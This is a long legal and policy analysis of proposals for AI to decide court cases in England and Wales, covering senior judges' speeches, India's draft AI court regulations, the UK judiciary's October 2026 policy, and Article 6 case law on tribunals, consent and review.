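Both men were forecasting how people would react, though, and Lord Reed had picked about the hardest example. A parent who has lost a child may feel very differently about who decided the case than a driver who has to pay a £60 parking ticket. The trust argument rules out AI decisions only in cases where people would refuse to accept them. Polls can give some idea of which cases those are, but the answer may change as people get used to the technology. Lord Reed's conclusion was conditional: "If we don't have proper checks [on AI], we could destroy trust."

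Vos replied in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, given at a human rights conference, by recalling a school debate about whether cameras could ever enforce speed limits. Most of those present thought people would never accept such a restriction on their liberty. Buckland told Saxton Bampfylde that a ride in a driverless car had frightened him only briefly, and he expected confidence to grow with familiarity. But he also thought that one or two bad cases could lead to public inquiries and set everything back.

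Speed cameras are a better argument for Lord Sales's model than for letting a machine make the final decision. A camera supplies evidence, and a driver who disputes the allegation can go to a magistrates' court. People may accept the cameras partly because they can challenge the allegation in court.

The eBay comparison, which Vos also uses, looks weaker in Lord Reed's account of it. The website takes the buyer and seller through online forms, and most settle. The remaining 10% or so can go to a human mediator. If most disputes end in agreement, they show that people will settle with a computer's help, but not that they will obey a computer that has ruled against them. Reed said he was not suggesting that the civil courts should work like eBay, though he thought the courts felt "out of reach for too many people".

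People can also trust a machine too much. Buckland cited the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office relied on faulty accounting software to prosecute the people who ran its branches. He blamed old technology and the lack of any way to challenge it. Lord Sales's proposal would let people challenge an AI decision in a human court. But human judges and juries convicted hundreds of innocent people in the Horizon cases, so a reviewing judge would be a safeguard only if she were prepared to disbelieve the computer.

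### Independence from the government

Sharp made her argument about judicial independence on 22 June 2026 at Inner Temple, one of the barristers' professional societies. Rozenberg reported in *Intelligence v Independence* that she was to retire that summer. Her lecture traced judges' protection to the Act of Settlement of 1701, which stopped the Crown from dismissing them at will. Only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove a senior judge today, so a judge can rule against ministers without fear of losing her job.

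Software has no such protection. Sharp pointed out that a model's output depends on choices about data, safety policies and what to reward in training, and on the supplier's commercial incentives. Those choices can affect justice even if nobody behaves improperly. A system optimised for "speed and settlement" might undervalue a public hearing, and one bought by the government might reflect the government's priorities. She expected a drift rather than a "dramatic coup by machine". Courts would first standardise their prompts and summaries, then their risk scores, and eventually their decisions.

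She also challenged the economic case made by Vos and Lord Briggs, who treat the shortage of money as a fact to which the courts must adapt. The Crown Court had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than twice the 2019 figure. In 2019–20, the Ministry of Justice gave the court service 21% less in real terms than in 2010–11. Sharp noted that every Lord Chancellor swears to provide the courts with adequate resources, and warned against AI as "a substitute for the public investment justice requires". This is a fair answer to "basic economics will dictate", since a government that can pay for software could in principle spend some of that money on judges. It is a weaker answer for a claimant who faces a 41-week wait for a hearing while the government has not provided the money.

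The threat to independence varies across Lord Sales's examples. In welfare and planning cases, the state is usually a party. If AI replaced the civil servant who makes the first decision, the courts would lose no independence, because the civil servant already works for the minister. If it replaced the tribunal that hears the appeal, the government could end up supplying the judge in its own case. Ministers have no stake in who wins a dispute between neighbours over a fence, though they may care how quickly it ends.

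Somebody must also choose which cases go to the machine. Sharp said that if AI picks out "low complexity" claims, the criteria it uses "matter profoundly". Lord Sales spoke of low-value claims, and a claim's value is easy to check. Complexity is a matter of judgement, so a court under pressure to clear its backlog might class claims as simple when they are not.

Her argument also applies to human judges who use AI. She worried about automation bias, which is people's tendency to defer to a system that seems neutral and technical. She also worried that an "attractive formulation" might narrow a judge's thinking without the judge noticing. Having a human sign the judgment does not solve either problem, and neither does using a more capable model, which judges would probably be even slower to question.

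The argument from independence would be much weaker if the judiciary controlled the choice of system, could inspect it and had to approve every update, although the courts would still depend on a few private suppliers. So the argument would still apply if AI became much better, but it does not rule out every AI decision. Lord Sales's human court answers only part of it, because a judge who reviews single cases could easily miss the drift that Sharp described.

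### Do language models reason like judges?

At Inner Temple, Sharp also explained that a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, turns text into numbers, weighs the relationships between words, and predicts what is most likely to come next. Developers then adjust the model with further training and filters. She said the result can be "beguilingly fluent, but false", and that coherence is not the same as judgment.

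Her outline of the technology is accurate, but it does not settle how well a model can decide a case, because predicting the next line of a good legal argument takes much of the skill needed to make one. In Plymouth, Sharp had cited the judiciary's October 2025 guidance, which said that current AI systems "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment was harsh at the time and is now out of date. Of all the objections to AI judges, this one is the most likely to weaken as the technology improves, and it has already weakened considerably.

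She had a better point about explanations. A judge gives reasons so that the parties can understand the decision and appeal if the reasons are bad. When somebody asks a model to justify its answer, it runs a new computation that may have nothing to do with how it reached that answer. The reasons in an AI judgment might therefore not be the ones behind the decision.

Human judges also sometimes decide by instinct and look for reasons afterwards. An appeal court can't see into a judge's mind, so it tests her written reasons against the law and the evidence. It could test a machine's reasons in the same way. But a judge has a duty to give her actual reasons, and a litigant is entitled to expect that she has. Nobody can give the same assurance about the reasons that present models produce.

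Sharp and Buckland both fear that AI would stop the law from developing. English judges make law as well as apply it, by adapting old principles to a changing society. Buckland illustrated the concern with a joke in which an algorithm walks into a bar, the barman asks what it wants to drink, and it says, "I don't know, what's everybody else drinking?" Sharp warned that if AI decisions joined the body of case law and later models were trained on them, the law could become a "closed loop of recycled data".

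This is a good reason to keep AI out of the appeal courts, whose decisions bind other judges, but it has little bearing on the small claims track, where judgments set no precedent. Lord Sales's human court would also allow the law to keep developing, but only if the important cases reached it, and they might not. Reed noted that researchers had predicted the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, and worried that such forecasts could discourage people from bringing claims with real merit. The claims most likely to change the law are often ones that past cases suggest will fail.

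He also raised a problem that gets worse as AI improves. If courts regularly used a program to recommend sentences, after some years there might be no separate body of human sentences to compare with the program's, and so no way to tell whether it had gone wrong. He compared this to drivers who rely on satnav and forget how to read a map. Three years later, Hilborne reported Lord Sales's similar worry about judges losing their skills. A court could reduce the risk by sending a random sample of cases to human judges every year, although it would have to keep paying for those judges.

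### India's draft ban

Indian judges have gone furthest towards turning these objections into rules. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published as a draft on 3 June, would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". A committee under Justice P.S. Narasimha prepared the draft, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026). The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) reported that judges had complained about AI tools that invented case law, some of which had influenced judgments.

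Under the draft, no court may reach a judgment, an order or a finding of fact by algorithm alone. A judge may treat AI output on the merits or the sentence only as advice, and must evaluate the question independently. Courts may not use AI to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend or abscond, or to assess whether a witness is credible. The draft calls these prohibitions "absolute" and allows no authority to relax them. It makes no exception for small claims or for parties who consent.

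The draft rules would therefore bar most of Lord Sales's suggestions in Indian courts. An AI ruling that took effect unless somebody asked for human review would break the ban, because the draft requires human review every time. His model might be allowed in planning or welfare if AI replaced only the official. The rules cover courts, tribunals and commissions that adjudicate, and would not obviously apply to a government department's own decisions.

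The same draft is surprisingly favourable to AI for everything else. It sets a presumption in favour of "responsible adoption", and a court that refuses to allow a tool must record its reasons. One regulation is titled "Innovation over Restraint". Officers must take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but the officer responsible can skip the check by giving written reasons. This is a strange gap in the safeguards, given that courts have already relied on invented cases.

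The rules are not yet in force, and the newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft on 24 November. The Supreme Court Advocates on Record Association, which represents lawyers who file cases in that court, urged caution over AI in its comments on the draft, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

The draft would conflict with the proposals of Justice Bagchi, who suggested AI divorce courts that same month and sits in the court that published it. It counts a ruling on a person's "status" as adjudication, which would seem to cover a divorce even when both spouses want one. It lets AI help decide which cases come first, but only under human supervision, whereas he wanted to take requests for early hearings away from humans completely. It also bars courts from using AI for "dispute-outcome prediction", which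 would rule out his plan for AI to predict the verdict before the lawyers begin to argue.

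## What the judiciary and the government have said

No official body appears to have responded to Lord Sales by early December 2026. That includes the Supreme Court, the Lady Chief Justice (who heads the judiciary of England and Wales), the Judicial Office that supports her, the Master of the Rolls and the Ministry of Justice. Their silence is not evidence of approval or disapproval. Judges seldom comment on each other's speeches, and Hilborne presented this one mainly as a warning about how to train young lawyers, so a press officer may well have seen nothing to answer.

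The two people a reporter would most naturally have asked were also new to their jobs. Sir Colin Birss succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls at the start of November. Alex Norris became Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, on 1 October (Bennett, 2026, *Alex Norris sworn in as Lord Chancellor on 1st October*).

Birss had a chance to discuss the subject on 20 November, four days before Hilborne's article, when he was due to give a lecture on "AI and Legal Reasoning", according to Scottish Legal News' *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*. No account of the lecture seems to have appeared, and he may have given it before Lord Sales spoke. The official position is therefore the one judges and ministers set out earlier.

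### The position statement of October 2026

Birss issued the judiciary's position statement on 9 October 2026 as its lead judge for AI. He was then president of the High Court's Business and Property Division, which seems to be a new title for the Chancellor of the High Court. He became Chancellor on 1 November 2025, according to the government press release *Appointment of the Chancellor of the High Court* (2025).

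Sources disagree on whether Birss is still lead judge for AI. Rozenberg wrote in *Judging AI* in June 2026 that Birss had given up the role on becoming Chancellor. But Scottish Legal News still described him as lead judge for AI in November 2026, and dated his appointment to 2023. Either way, the judge who issued the policy is now head of civil justice and has more influence than almost anyone over how the courts handle small claims.

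Rozenberg described Birss as probably the first senior judge to put an AI-generated paragraph in a judgment. In April 2026 Birss told City lawyers that judges were using AI to help anonymise their judgments, especially in family cases. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reported that the judge writes the judgment in the normal way, and the AI then suggests changes that the judge can accept or reject. The AI is therefore used only after the judge has decided the case.

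In its October policy, the judiciary called its approach "cautious but positive" and said it would adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News reported that, under the policy, AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion.

The second of these rules prohibits more than AI decisions. A judge who let a chatbot choose which witness to believe would break it, even if she wrote and signed the judgment herself. It would probably also prohibit the AI-drafted judgments that worried Lord Briggs, which a judge merely approves. But "displace" is vague. A summary that leaves out an important letter can change how a judge sees the evidence without displacing her assessment of it.

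The judiciary has started with work it considers lower-risk. Its pilots have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, rewriting documents in accessible language, building chronologies, analysing documents and administrative tasks. Some of these are riskier than they sound. For example, if a builder and a customer disagree about whether she approved extra work before or after he did it, the case depends mostly on the chronology.

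Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the United Kingdom, protect it to the standard a business would expect and have no access to the web. These conditions deal with confidentiality and security more than accuracy. The judiciary relies mainly on judges to ensure accuracy. They must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and they remain fully accountable for it.

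The pilots also tested how reliable the tools were and how much checking they needed. The judiciary said the lessons had shaped its statement, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). The article gives no error rates or time savings, so readers can't tell whether a judge who checks everything properly still saves time.

A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, oversees all this. It must consider the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can go ahead, and staff or judges can take concerns to it. The Judicial College, which trains judges, provides courses and practical support. The steering group partly addresses Sharp's concern about software bought by the government, because it gives judges a say before a tool reaches the courtroom. It would address her concern more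 fully if it could also inspect the models and approve each update, but Scottish Legal News does not report that it can.

The judiciary has promised to keep its approach under review as the technology develops and as pilots reveal new risks or a need for change. Scottish Legal News mentions no fixed date. The judiciary has been quick to revise its AI guidance for judges, which it first published in December 2023 and updated twice in 2025. So the rule that AI may not replace judges is current policy, not a permanent commitment like the absolute prohibitions in India's draft.

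Birss has shown more public interest in making the courts accessible than in automating their decisions. He said, either to Legal Futures or to an audience it covered, that access for individuals and small businesses was the question he wanted to consider as Master of the Rolls.

He also accepted that AI was opening up access to justice, despite the problems it brought. Vos and Lord Briggs had started from the same concern, but Birss has not publicly concluded, as Vos has, that machines will inevitably decide some cases.

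### Which judges the policy covers

The position statement covers AI tools used "by or on behalf of the judiciary" of England and Wales. It guides senior judges when they deal with the Judicial Office, the court service and the Ministry of Justice over training, pilots and the adoption of new tools. It is a policy and has no legislative force.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) also gives individual judges more practical advice. It warns them about bias and invented material and tells them not to put private information into public chatbots. It applies to judges under the Lady Chief Justice or the Senior President of Tribunals, including those in the county court, the Crown Court, the High Court, the Court of Appeal and most tribunals, among them the one that hears benefit appeals. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own judiciaries.

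The Supreme Court has its own president and administration, so the October policy does not appear to bind Lord Sales or his colleagues. Even if it did, it would govern their use of AI tools, not the ideas they raise at conferences.

Lord Sales has no power to start an experiment in the county court. Lord Briggs won't have that power either when he replaces Lord Reed as president of the Supreme Court in January 2027, an appointment confirmed in the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's *Lord Briggs confirmed as the next President of the Supreme Court*. Lord Sales and Lord Briggs, who will then be the court's two most senior judges, have both discussed AI decisions in small disputes.

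### What ministers have said

Ministers have generally left judges to set their own rules on AI. In December 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what safeguards protected judicial independence, accuracy and transparency when courts used AI. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, replied that "the independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies" and pointed to the published guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). This approach respects the judges' independence, but the ministry can't leave all decisions about AI to them because it also develops and pays for many of the tools.

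In June 2026 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister and Lord Chancellor, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. He presented them as a way to tackle record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). His ministry planned to test whether AI could analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial, Scottish Legal News reported. Judges also wanted to use AI to group similar cases, according to So (2026), in *UK Government to develop artificial intelligence legal assistants*.

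The government has begun with serious crime, where Lammy's assistants only help a judge prepare. Lord Sales was most cautious about serious crime, but he was talking about AI making the decision. Officials set limits according to the task the AI will do, so it may help with a murder trial but may not decide a £50 parking dispute. Lord Sales went by the kind of case, and on his approach the parking dispute would be one of the first places to experiment.

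If the software for identifying trial-ready cases wrongly marks a case as unready, a defendant may spend longer in custody and a victim may wait longer to give evidence, and neither is likely to find out why. The judge who manages the list would need to check the cases the software passed over as well as the ones it picked.

Approved judicial tools can't use the web, so somebody would have to supply the AI research assistant with a reliable, current database of cases and statutes. Otherwise it might miss a recent Court of Appeal decision or cite one that doesn't exist.

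Lammy also expected AI to save "thousands of days" of ministry staff time, according to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026). That may be worth having, but the forecast does not cover the quality of justice. In August, Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reported a review's finding that the justice system measured AI only by operational efficiency, not by whether it helped people with their legal problems. This would be a serious weakness in any trial of AI decisions, because a court could report that its small claims took a day instead of 41 weeks without knowing how many judgments were wrong.

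Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, gave the fullest recent account of the government's approach at a City of London Law Society conference on 15 September 2026. She said there was "no choice but to embrace" the opportunities of AI. She did not want a "two-tier system" in which leading law firms used the latest tools while the courts were "stuck in the analogue age", according to Rose (2026), in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*.

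Her examples for judges were transcription and case summaries. For the public, she asked whether AI could lead people to the right resources and to "sources of human legal advice". She also praised the AI Growth Lab for legal services, where companies can test new products safely before selling them. Rose does not report that she proposed AI decisions or ruled them out. She was speaking to commercial lawyers about economic growth and the international appeal of English law, so the omission is weak evidence of her views on AI deciding claims over unpaid bills. She said the government would launch its strategy for legal services at a summit in December.

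### How Lord Sales's ideas compare with current policy and law

Lord Sales's suggestions would need different kinds of permission, partly because some can be read in two ways. The policy answers below follow from the October statement. The legal answers are less certain because the courts have not had to rule on most of the questions.

| Possible arrangement | Change of judicial policy? | Change in the law? |
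|---|---|---|
| Parties agree privately, outside the courts, to accept an AI decision | No | Probably not for a simple contract; perhaps for arbitration |
| Parties to a court case agree to an AI decision | Yes | Almost certainly |
| AI replaces the official in a welfare, planning or regulatory case, subject to review by a human court | No | Perhaps not for welfare; probably for many other decisions |
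| AI replaces the tribunal that hears a challenge to the official | Yes | Almost certainly |
| AI decides low-value civil claims in the county court | Yes | Almost certainly |

Two companies can already agree by contract to accept an outside expert's valuation, and they could probably agree to accept a machine's. The judiciary's policy would not stop them, because no judge would be using the tool. The law is less clear on whether an AI could act as an arbitrator. The Arbitration Act 1996 describes an arbitrator's authority as personal and provides that it ends with the arbitrator's death, which suggests that Parliament had a human in mind. Until a court or Parliament settled the point, companies that wanted a court to enforce an AI's ruling as an arbitration award would be taking a risk.

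Consent would make much less difference inside the courts. Scottish Legal News reports no exception to the October policy for parties who agree to an AI decision, so the judiciary would have to write one. That would not be enough, because statutes set out who can sit as a judge in the county court and the tribunals, and they do not include software. The government needed an Act of Parliament in 2018 to let authorised court staff carry out more of the judges' routine functions, so an AI would very likely need one too.

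Lord Sales's "specialist first-instance decision-maker" could be the easiest of his ideas to introduce. If AI replaced a benefits official, the judiciary's policy would not apply, because it doesn't cover tools that government departments use for their own decisions. Social security law has also allowed a computer to make benefit decisions since 1998, provided that an official is responsible for its operation. Parliament was presumably thinking of software that applied fixed rules. A claimant could argue that it never meant to let AI weigh medical evidence about whether she can work, but the government would at least have a statute to rely on.

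Planning law usually gives the decision to a council, an inspector or a minister, who often have to balance competing interests. Lord Sales's account of discretionary powers like these in November 2025 implies that many planning and regulatory decisions would need new legislation before AI could make them.

Low-value claims would be the hardest to fit within the present rules, although Lord Sales thought them an obvious place to experiment. The AI would be doing a judge's job, so both the policy and the law would have to change.

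But an experiment could start with small claims that judges have already decided. The court service could give an AI the papers from those cases, then ask experienced judges to assess the AI's decisions and the original ones without knowing which were which. Because the AI's answers wouldn't affect anybody, this shouldn't require an exception to the October policy or a new Act, though the steering group would have to approve the use of the data. The experiment would also begin to provide the error rates for judges and machines that Vos's argument lacks.

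## Would an AI decision be a fair trial?

Article 6 would apply as soon as an AI's ruling bound somebody. Lord Sales suggested that the parties could waive part of the right, or that a human court could review the AI's decision. The case law supports both ways of complying, but it gives very little support to AI deciding low-value civil claims without the parties' consent. Hilborne reported that Lord Sales thought low-value civil claims were an obvious area for experiments.

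Suppose a tenant in England moves out of a rented flat and her landlord keeps £900 of the deposit because of a stained carpet. She says the stain was there when she moved in, he says it wasn't, and neither took photographs. Landlords must protect deposits through an approved scheme. The schemes offer free adjudication, but only if both sides agree to it. The landlord refuses, so she sues him in the county court. Suppose also that an AI there reads both statements, believes the landlord and rejects her claim.

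### Can software be a tribunal?

In his Durham speech of May 2025, Vos asked whether an AI could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" that article 6 requires. His answer was in effect "probably not", though he could see both sides. He argued that a machine can mimic independence, but that its programming and training always dictate its response. He accepted that upbringing and education shape human judges too, but for him the "crucial difference" was that machines have no emotions and so cannot actually show mercy or sympathy.

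That difference is hard to find in the case law. To decide whether a tribunal is independent, the Strasbourg court looks at how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether the tribunal looks independent. To decide whether it is impartial, the court considers whether a member is actually biased and whether an observer would have good reason to fear bias. A judge who shows no sympathy for anybody can pass all of these tests.

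An AI judge might not be independent of whoever controls it. In Ali Rıza and Others v Turkey (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found reason to doubt the independence of a football federation's arbitration committee because the federation's board had such wide powers over how the committee was organised and run. According to *Key Theme* (2025), the court registry's summary of its arbitration cases, members of a tribunal must be free from pressure and receive no instructions. A language model runs on instructions, and if the Ministry of Justice could rewrite them, or replace the model whenever it disliked the results, the tenant could argue that the AI was no more independent than the committee.

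The words "established by law" look easier to satisfy, since Parliament could pass an Act, and Vos treated them as mainly a matter of domestic rules. But in 2020 the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's most senior bench, read more into them. Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland concerned a minister who had departed from an expert committee's ranking when she chose judges for a new appeal court. The Grand Chamber said that a tribunal consists of judges selected on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. An AI might well meet the competence requirement, but moral integrity is hard to attribute to software, and a court that read the passage literally could reject an AI tribunal on that ground alone. However, the passage was about political patronage, and the judges had no reason to consider machines.

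The Strasbourg court has also been flexible about what counts as a tribunal. A tribunal doesn't have to be an ordinary court, and may decide only a few specific issues, provided that it offers the right guarantees. The Strasbourg court accepted the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private body in Lausanne, partly because that body decided all questions of fact and law under legal rules and a set procedure, and its decisions could be appealed to Switzerland's highest court. A well-designed AI system could fit that description, but every body the Strasbourg court has accepted had human members.

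The Strasbourg court does not appear to have answered Vos's question. In Edinburgh in April 2026, Vos called it "massively difficult". In his August lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), he acknowledged that some people disagreed with his view.

Other lawyers have discussed the question without settling it. *Justice in the machine age*, a commentary by four Hogan Lovells lawyers, treats the idea as obviously attractive and article 6 as an "equally obvious" legal constraint on it. Mackenzie (2025), in *AI as a tool*, a newsletter for adjudicators, says more firmly that AI is not human and is "therefore not capable of exercising discretion". That is more a definition than an argument, because a model can choose between two lawful outcomes, and the question is whether the law should recognise its choice. Even if Mackenzie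 is right, the tenant's case involves little discretion, since it depends on when somebody stained a carpet.

In Durham, Vos also worried about the consequences of his answer. If a machine cannot be a tribunal, he said, article 6 may be breached every time machine learning informs a judicial decision, and the Convention might need to be "softened or adjusted". This seems to go too far, because judges have always relied on textbooks, expert witnesses and assistants, none of which is an independent tribunal. The judge is still the tribunal as long as she really decides the case. His worry is sound only where a judge approves the machine's answer without thinking about it.

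### What counts as consent

If a party agrees to an AI decision, the AI may not need to be a proper tribunal. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that people may give up their right to a court in favour of arbitration if their agreement is "free, lawful and unequivocal". Waiving some rights also requires minimum safeguards in proportion to their importance.

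The earlier cases had involved businesses. A Tunisian businessman had signed an arbitration agreement with Colgate, and a group of engineering companies had accepted one to win work from CERN, the nuclear research organisation. The court thought they had all chosen freely, because they could have done business with somebody else. In the Colgate case, Tabbane v Switzerland (2016), the businessman had also given up his right to challenge the arbitrators' award in the Swiss courts, and the Strasbourg court accepted that too. As Wolters Kluwer's *ECtHR* explains, the parties must be free to choose arbitration over the state courts and must unequivocally give up the right to challenge the award.

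Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had much less choice. She was contesting a two-year suspension, and her sport's international federation let skaters compete only if they agreed to take disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. No law made her agree, but she could not otherwise have earned a living from skating at that level. The Strasbourg court therefore treated the arbitration as compulsory, so the tribunal had to provide everything article 6 requires. The judges found the tribunal independent enough but held that she should have had a public hearing.

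Agreeing to a private tribunal doesn't mean accepting every defect later discovered in it. Adrian Mutu, a footballer, had lost a claim for damages brought by his former club, Chelsea, and argued that players had no real power to refuse arbitration. The court found that he had consented freely, since he hadn't shown that every other club would have turned him away if he had insisted on the ordinary courts. But he had objected during the arbitration to the arbitrator Chelsea picked, and the court held that he had not unequivocally given up his right to an impartial one.

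British courts apply a similar test. In Millar v Dickson (2001), Scottish defendants had appeared before temporary sheriffs, who were judges on short appointments. The Lord Advocate, who runs Scotland's prosecution service, had a say in whether those appointments were renewed. The defendants hadn't complained at the time, but the Privy Council held that their silence was not a waiver, which has to be "voluntary, informed and unequivocal", because they hadn't known the facts that made the sheriffs' independence doubtful.

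Millar is probably the most useful case for working out what a litigant must know about an AI system. On its reasoning, the tenant needs to know any fact that might make her doubt the system's independence, such as who built it, who can change it, and whether the supplier also sells software to landlords. If she learned such a fact only after she lost, she would be in much the same position as the Scottish defendants. If the supplier replaced the model between her consent and the ruling, she could argue that she had agreed to a different one.

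She would also need to know that no human would consider her case before the ruling bound her, what evidence the system would take into account, how often it got similar cases wrong, and what she could do if she lost. She wouldn't need to understand neural networks. A company that appoints an arbitrator doesn't know how his brain works, but it can find out who he is, who has paid him and how he has decided other cases.

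The Strasbourg court is part of the Council of Europe, whose commission on the efficiency of justice adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in courts in 2018. It says courts should tell users in clear language whether an AI's answer is binding, what other options they have, and that they have a right to legal advice and to a court. Users should also be able to object to AI handling their case and go directly to a court that complies with article 6. This is a good start, but it doesn't mention error rates, and a tenant could receive all of this without learning how reliable the system was.

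### The deposit claim with consent

Suppose first that the landlord put the AI clause in the tenancy agreement, which the tenant signed two years before the carpet dispute. If she could easily have rented from someone else, her position seems a bit like Mutu's. If most landlords in the city used the same clause, it seems more like Pechstein's, since a tenant needs a home even more than a professional skater needs to compete.

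Under English consumer law, if the landlord lets property as a business, a clause that sends a claim of £5,000 or less to arbitration is automatically unfair under the Arbitration Act 1996 and does not bind the tenant. Using an AI as the arbitrator would not avoid this rule. Hogan Lovells' lawyers expect businesses to build increasingly automated dispute procedures into their customer terms, as far as regulation permits. For claims the size of hers, businesses may not be allowed to make the result binding.

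If she agrees only after the dispute has begun, the wait for a judge may still put pressure on her. In Deweer v Belgium (1980), a butcher paid a sum to settle a pricing charge because the authorities would otherwise have closed his shop until his trial. The European Court of Human Rights held that he had given up his trial under constraint. Waiting 41 weeks for £900 is far less serious than losing a business, so most tenants who chose the AI to avoid the queue would probably have chosen freely. But article 6 also requires a hearing within a reasonable time. If the wait were long enough to breach that requirement, the government could hardly rely on her having chosen the AI to avoid it.

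A more basic uncertainty is whether parties in the county court can validly waive the right to an impartial decision-maker at all. The arbitration cases concern private tribunals, and in Beg S.p.a. v Italy (2021) Strasbourg left open whether the right can be waived in ordinary court proceedings, as the registry's summary records. Parties can waive a public hearing in court, but giving up an impartial decision-maker would be a much larger waiver. Strasbourg also refuses to recognise a waiver that runs counter to an important public interest. A dispute over a carpet is unlikely to raise one, but a test case about a standard clause used by thousands of landlords might.

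Lord Sales was therefore right that waiver has a "recognised place" in the law, but much of that law concerns people who had agreed to settle their disputes outside the courts. Vos's example of commercial parties who agree to a machine's decision fits that law better, though in Sydney he foresaw that a losing company might resist enforcement abroad by arguing that a machine's award was contrary to public policy. The New York Convention, the main treaty on foreign awards, allows that ground.

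If the tenant knowingly chose private AI arbitration over a judge and then lost, she could not simply ask a court to look at the carpet again. She could complain that the AI had no power to decide, or that a serious irregularity had caused her substantial injustice, and the 1996 Act does not let the parties contract out of those challenges. If she had instead chosen an AI ruling in the county court, she would need permission to appeal. The usual limits on appeals would be fairly easy to justify here, because she had turned down a human hearing. This version would probably comply with article 6, if the Strasbourg court allowed the waiver at all.

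### What "full jurisdiction" means

Lord Sales's second route, which does not depend on anyone's consent, comes from cases in which an official or a professional body made the first decision and a court could review it.

Albert and Le Compte v Belgium (1983) concerned two doctors disciplined by their professional association. The European Court of Human Rights held that such a body need not comply with article 6 itself if the doctor can then go to a court that does comply and has "full jurisdiction". The association had heard the Belgian doctors' cases in private, and they could not then go to such a court because Belgium's highest court could not re-examine the facts or decide whether the penalty was too severe.

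In Bryan v United Kingdom (1995), the Strasbourg court accepted much less than full jurisdiction in the literal sense, which would let the reviewing court decide everything again. English judicial review doesn't allow that. A council had ordered Mr Bryan to demolish two brick buildings he had put up without planning permission, and a planning inspector upheld most of the order. The inspector was not independent, because the minister could end his appointment at any time, and the High Court could hear an appeal only on points of law. The Strasbourg court still found no breach. It considered the subject of the decision, how the inspector had reached it and what Mr Bryan was disputing. Planning involves policy and specialist judgement, the inspector had followed a careful, court-like procedure, and the High Court could have overturned a finding that was irrational or had no evidence to support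 it.

This reasoning could fairly easily apply to an AI in the inspector's place. A judge is not obviously better placed to decide whether a building spoils a stretch of countryside, and the decision has to follow policies that ministers and councils have already published. But Strasbourg still required the inspector to act fairly. An AI that took no submissions, or gave reasons too vague for the High Court to test, would lose much of the protection that Bryan provides. The reviewing judge would also need the skill to recognise a bad planning decision that the AI had written up well.

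The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, extended the approach to social housing in Runa Begum v Tower Hamlets (2003). Runa Begum was homeless and refused a flat the council offered her, complaining of drugs and racism in the area. A council manager reviewed the case and decided the flat was suitable. Begum could appeal to the county court only on a point of law. The Law Lords accepted that the manager was not independent and had needed to resolve some disputed facts. They held that the limited appeal was still enough, because those facts were part of a wider judgement about how to allocate scarce housing. They did not want welfare decisions to become a series of trials, or legal procedure to use up money the council could spend on homes.

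That reasoning is the best support for Lord Sales's model, because it allows for disputed facts and gives weight to cost. But it relies on the experience of housing officers, so the government would have to show that an AI had an equivalent.

Three years later, Strasbourg set the limit in Tsfayo v United Kingdom (2006). Mrs Tsfayo, an asylum seeker from Ethiopia, had claimed housing benefit late and asked for backdated payments, which she could have only if she had good cause for the delay. A review board didn't believe her explanation. Its members were councillors from the same council that would have had to pay part of the money. She went to the High Court, which could not hear her evidence again or decide for itself whether she was honest. Strasbourg held that she had not had a fair hearing, because the board needed no specialist knowledge to decide whether she was telling the truth, and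 that decision was not incidental to a wider question of policy.

If an AI replaced the councillors, one of Mrs Tsfayo's complaints would be weaker, because software has no council budget to protect, although its owner might. Her other complaint, that no independent tribunal had decided whether to believe her, would remain unless the AI itself counted as one. Lord Sales's model suits planning because the disputed point is usually a policy judgement that a court would leave to specialists anyway. In a simple welfare dispute, the disputed point may be whether one person is lying, and a court that cannot reconsider that has not really reviewed the decision.

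Welfare law has since changed, and the benefits tribunal now decides the facts afresh. An AI could therefore make the official's decision even in a case like Mrs Tsfayo's, and the tribunal would correct any breach. But if the AI replaced the tribunal, the next appeal would be on points of law only, so the problem in Tsfayo would return.

The line is less clear than this suggests. In Ali v United Kingdom (2015), a homeless woman said that she had never received a letter warning her what would happen if she refused an offer of housing. The council's reviewing officer decided that she had received it, and the county court could not reopen the point. This was a simple question of fact, but the Strasbourg court still found no breach, because the question had come up within a broad housing scheme and the officer had followed a fair procedure. A government defending AI welfare decisions would cite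 Ali, and the claimant would cite Tsfayo. Which side had the better argument would probably depend on whether the disputed fact was the whole case or one small part of it.

Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making in government*, the law firm's note on Lord Sales's November 2025 lecture, reports that he wanted Parliament to give explicit guidance so that judges would not have to improvise.

### The deposit claim without consent

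Suppose the county court sends the tenant's claim to the AI whether or not she agrees. The planning and housing cases don't help the government much here, because they make allowances for officials who run public schemes. An argument between a landlord and a tenant about a carpet involves no such scheme. It is an ordinary civil dispute, and it belongs to the courts.

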